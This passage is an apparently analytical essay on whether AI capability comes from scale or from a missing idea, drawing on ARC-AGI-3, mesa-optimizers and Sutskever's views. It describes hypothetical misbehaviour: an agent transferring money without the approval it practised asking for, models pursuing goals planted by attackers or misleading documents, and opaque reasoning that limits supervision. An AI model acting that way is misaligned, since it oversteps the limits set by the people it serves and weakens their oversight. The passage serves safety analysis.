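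The same separation would make mistakes more dangerous, because the model would pursue an unwanted goal as competently as any other. Such a goal could come from an attacker, a misleading document or a flaw in training. Hubinger and colleagues worried about one case of this, a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 never state a goal, so the benchmark rewards models for choosing one themselves. A wrong guess wastes a few moves and soon becomes obvious. An agent managing a company's accounts may also have to infer what its employer wants, but it gets no signal that it has succeeded.

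A collection of narrower procedures would pose a different problem, since there would be no single goal to find or correct. The model's behavior in a new situation would depend on which procedure the situation happened to trigger. The image model that brightened medical scans when asked to remove noise is a harmless example. An agent that had practiced asking for approval before paying in an online shop might still transfer money without asking in unfamiliar banking software, and safety tests in the shop would not have revealed this. But such a model would be less likely to carry out a long, coherent plan in areas where it had never trained.

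Search outside the network is the easiest kind to supervise. A person can read the program in which Schema describes a game, or the files in which Frieder's agents record their guesses, and can limit how many copies run. Supervision is harder with the provider adapter. It gives Astra its best scores by preserving reasoning that ARC Prize calls opaque, so whoever runs it can't read everything the model relies on.

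Neither reading implies that capable systems are safe. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes today's models as tied to their training, but it also says they can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback. Breaking into computers is such a field, because plenty has been written about it and an attack either works or fails. A model with no general search could do serious harm there, and a harness could supply much of the planning it lacked.

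Sutskever's forecast isn't reassuring either. He expects researchers to find what current systems are missing. Patel suggested to him that copies of the resulting learner could each master a different job and then pool what they had learned. Sutskever said "the whole problem is the power" when asked how to make this go well.

The readings imply different warning signs. If scale is what matters, dangerous abilities should arrive with larger training runs, which governments can track through chips and data centers. If an idea is missing, someone could find it with much less notice. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, trained on two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute could miss the next such discovery until someone scaled it up.
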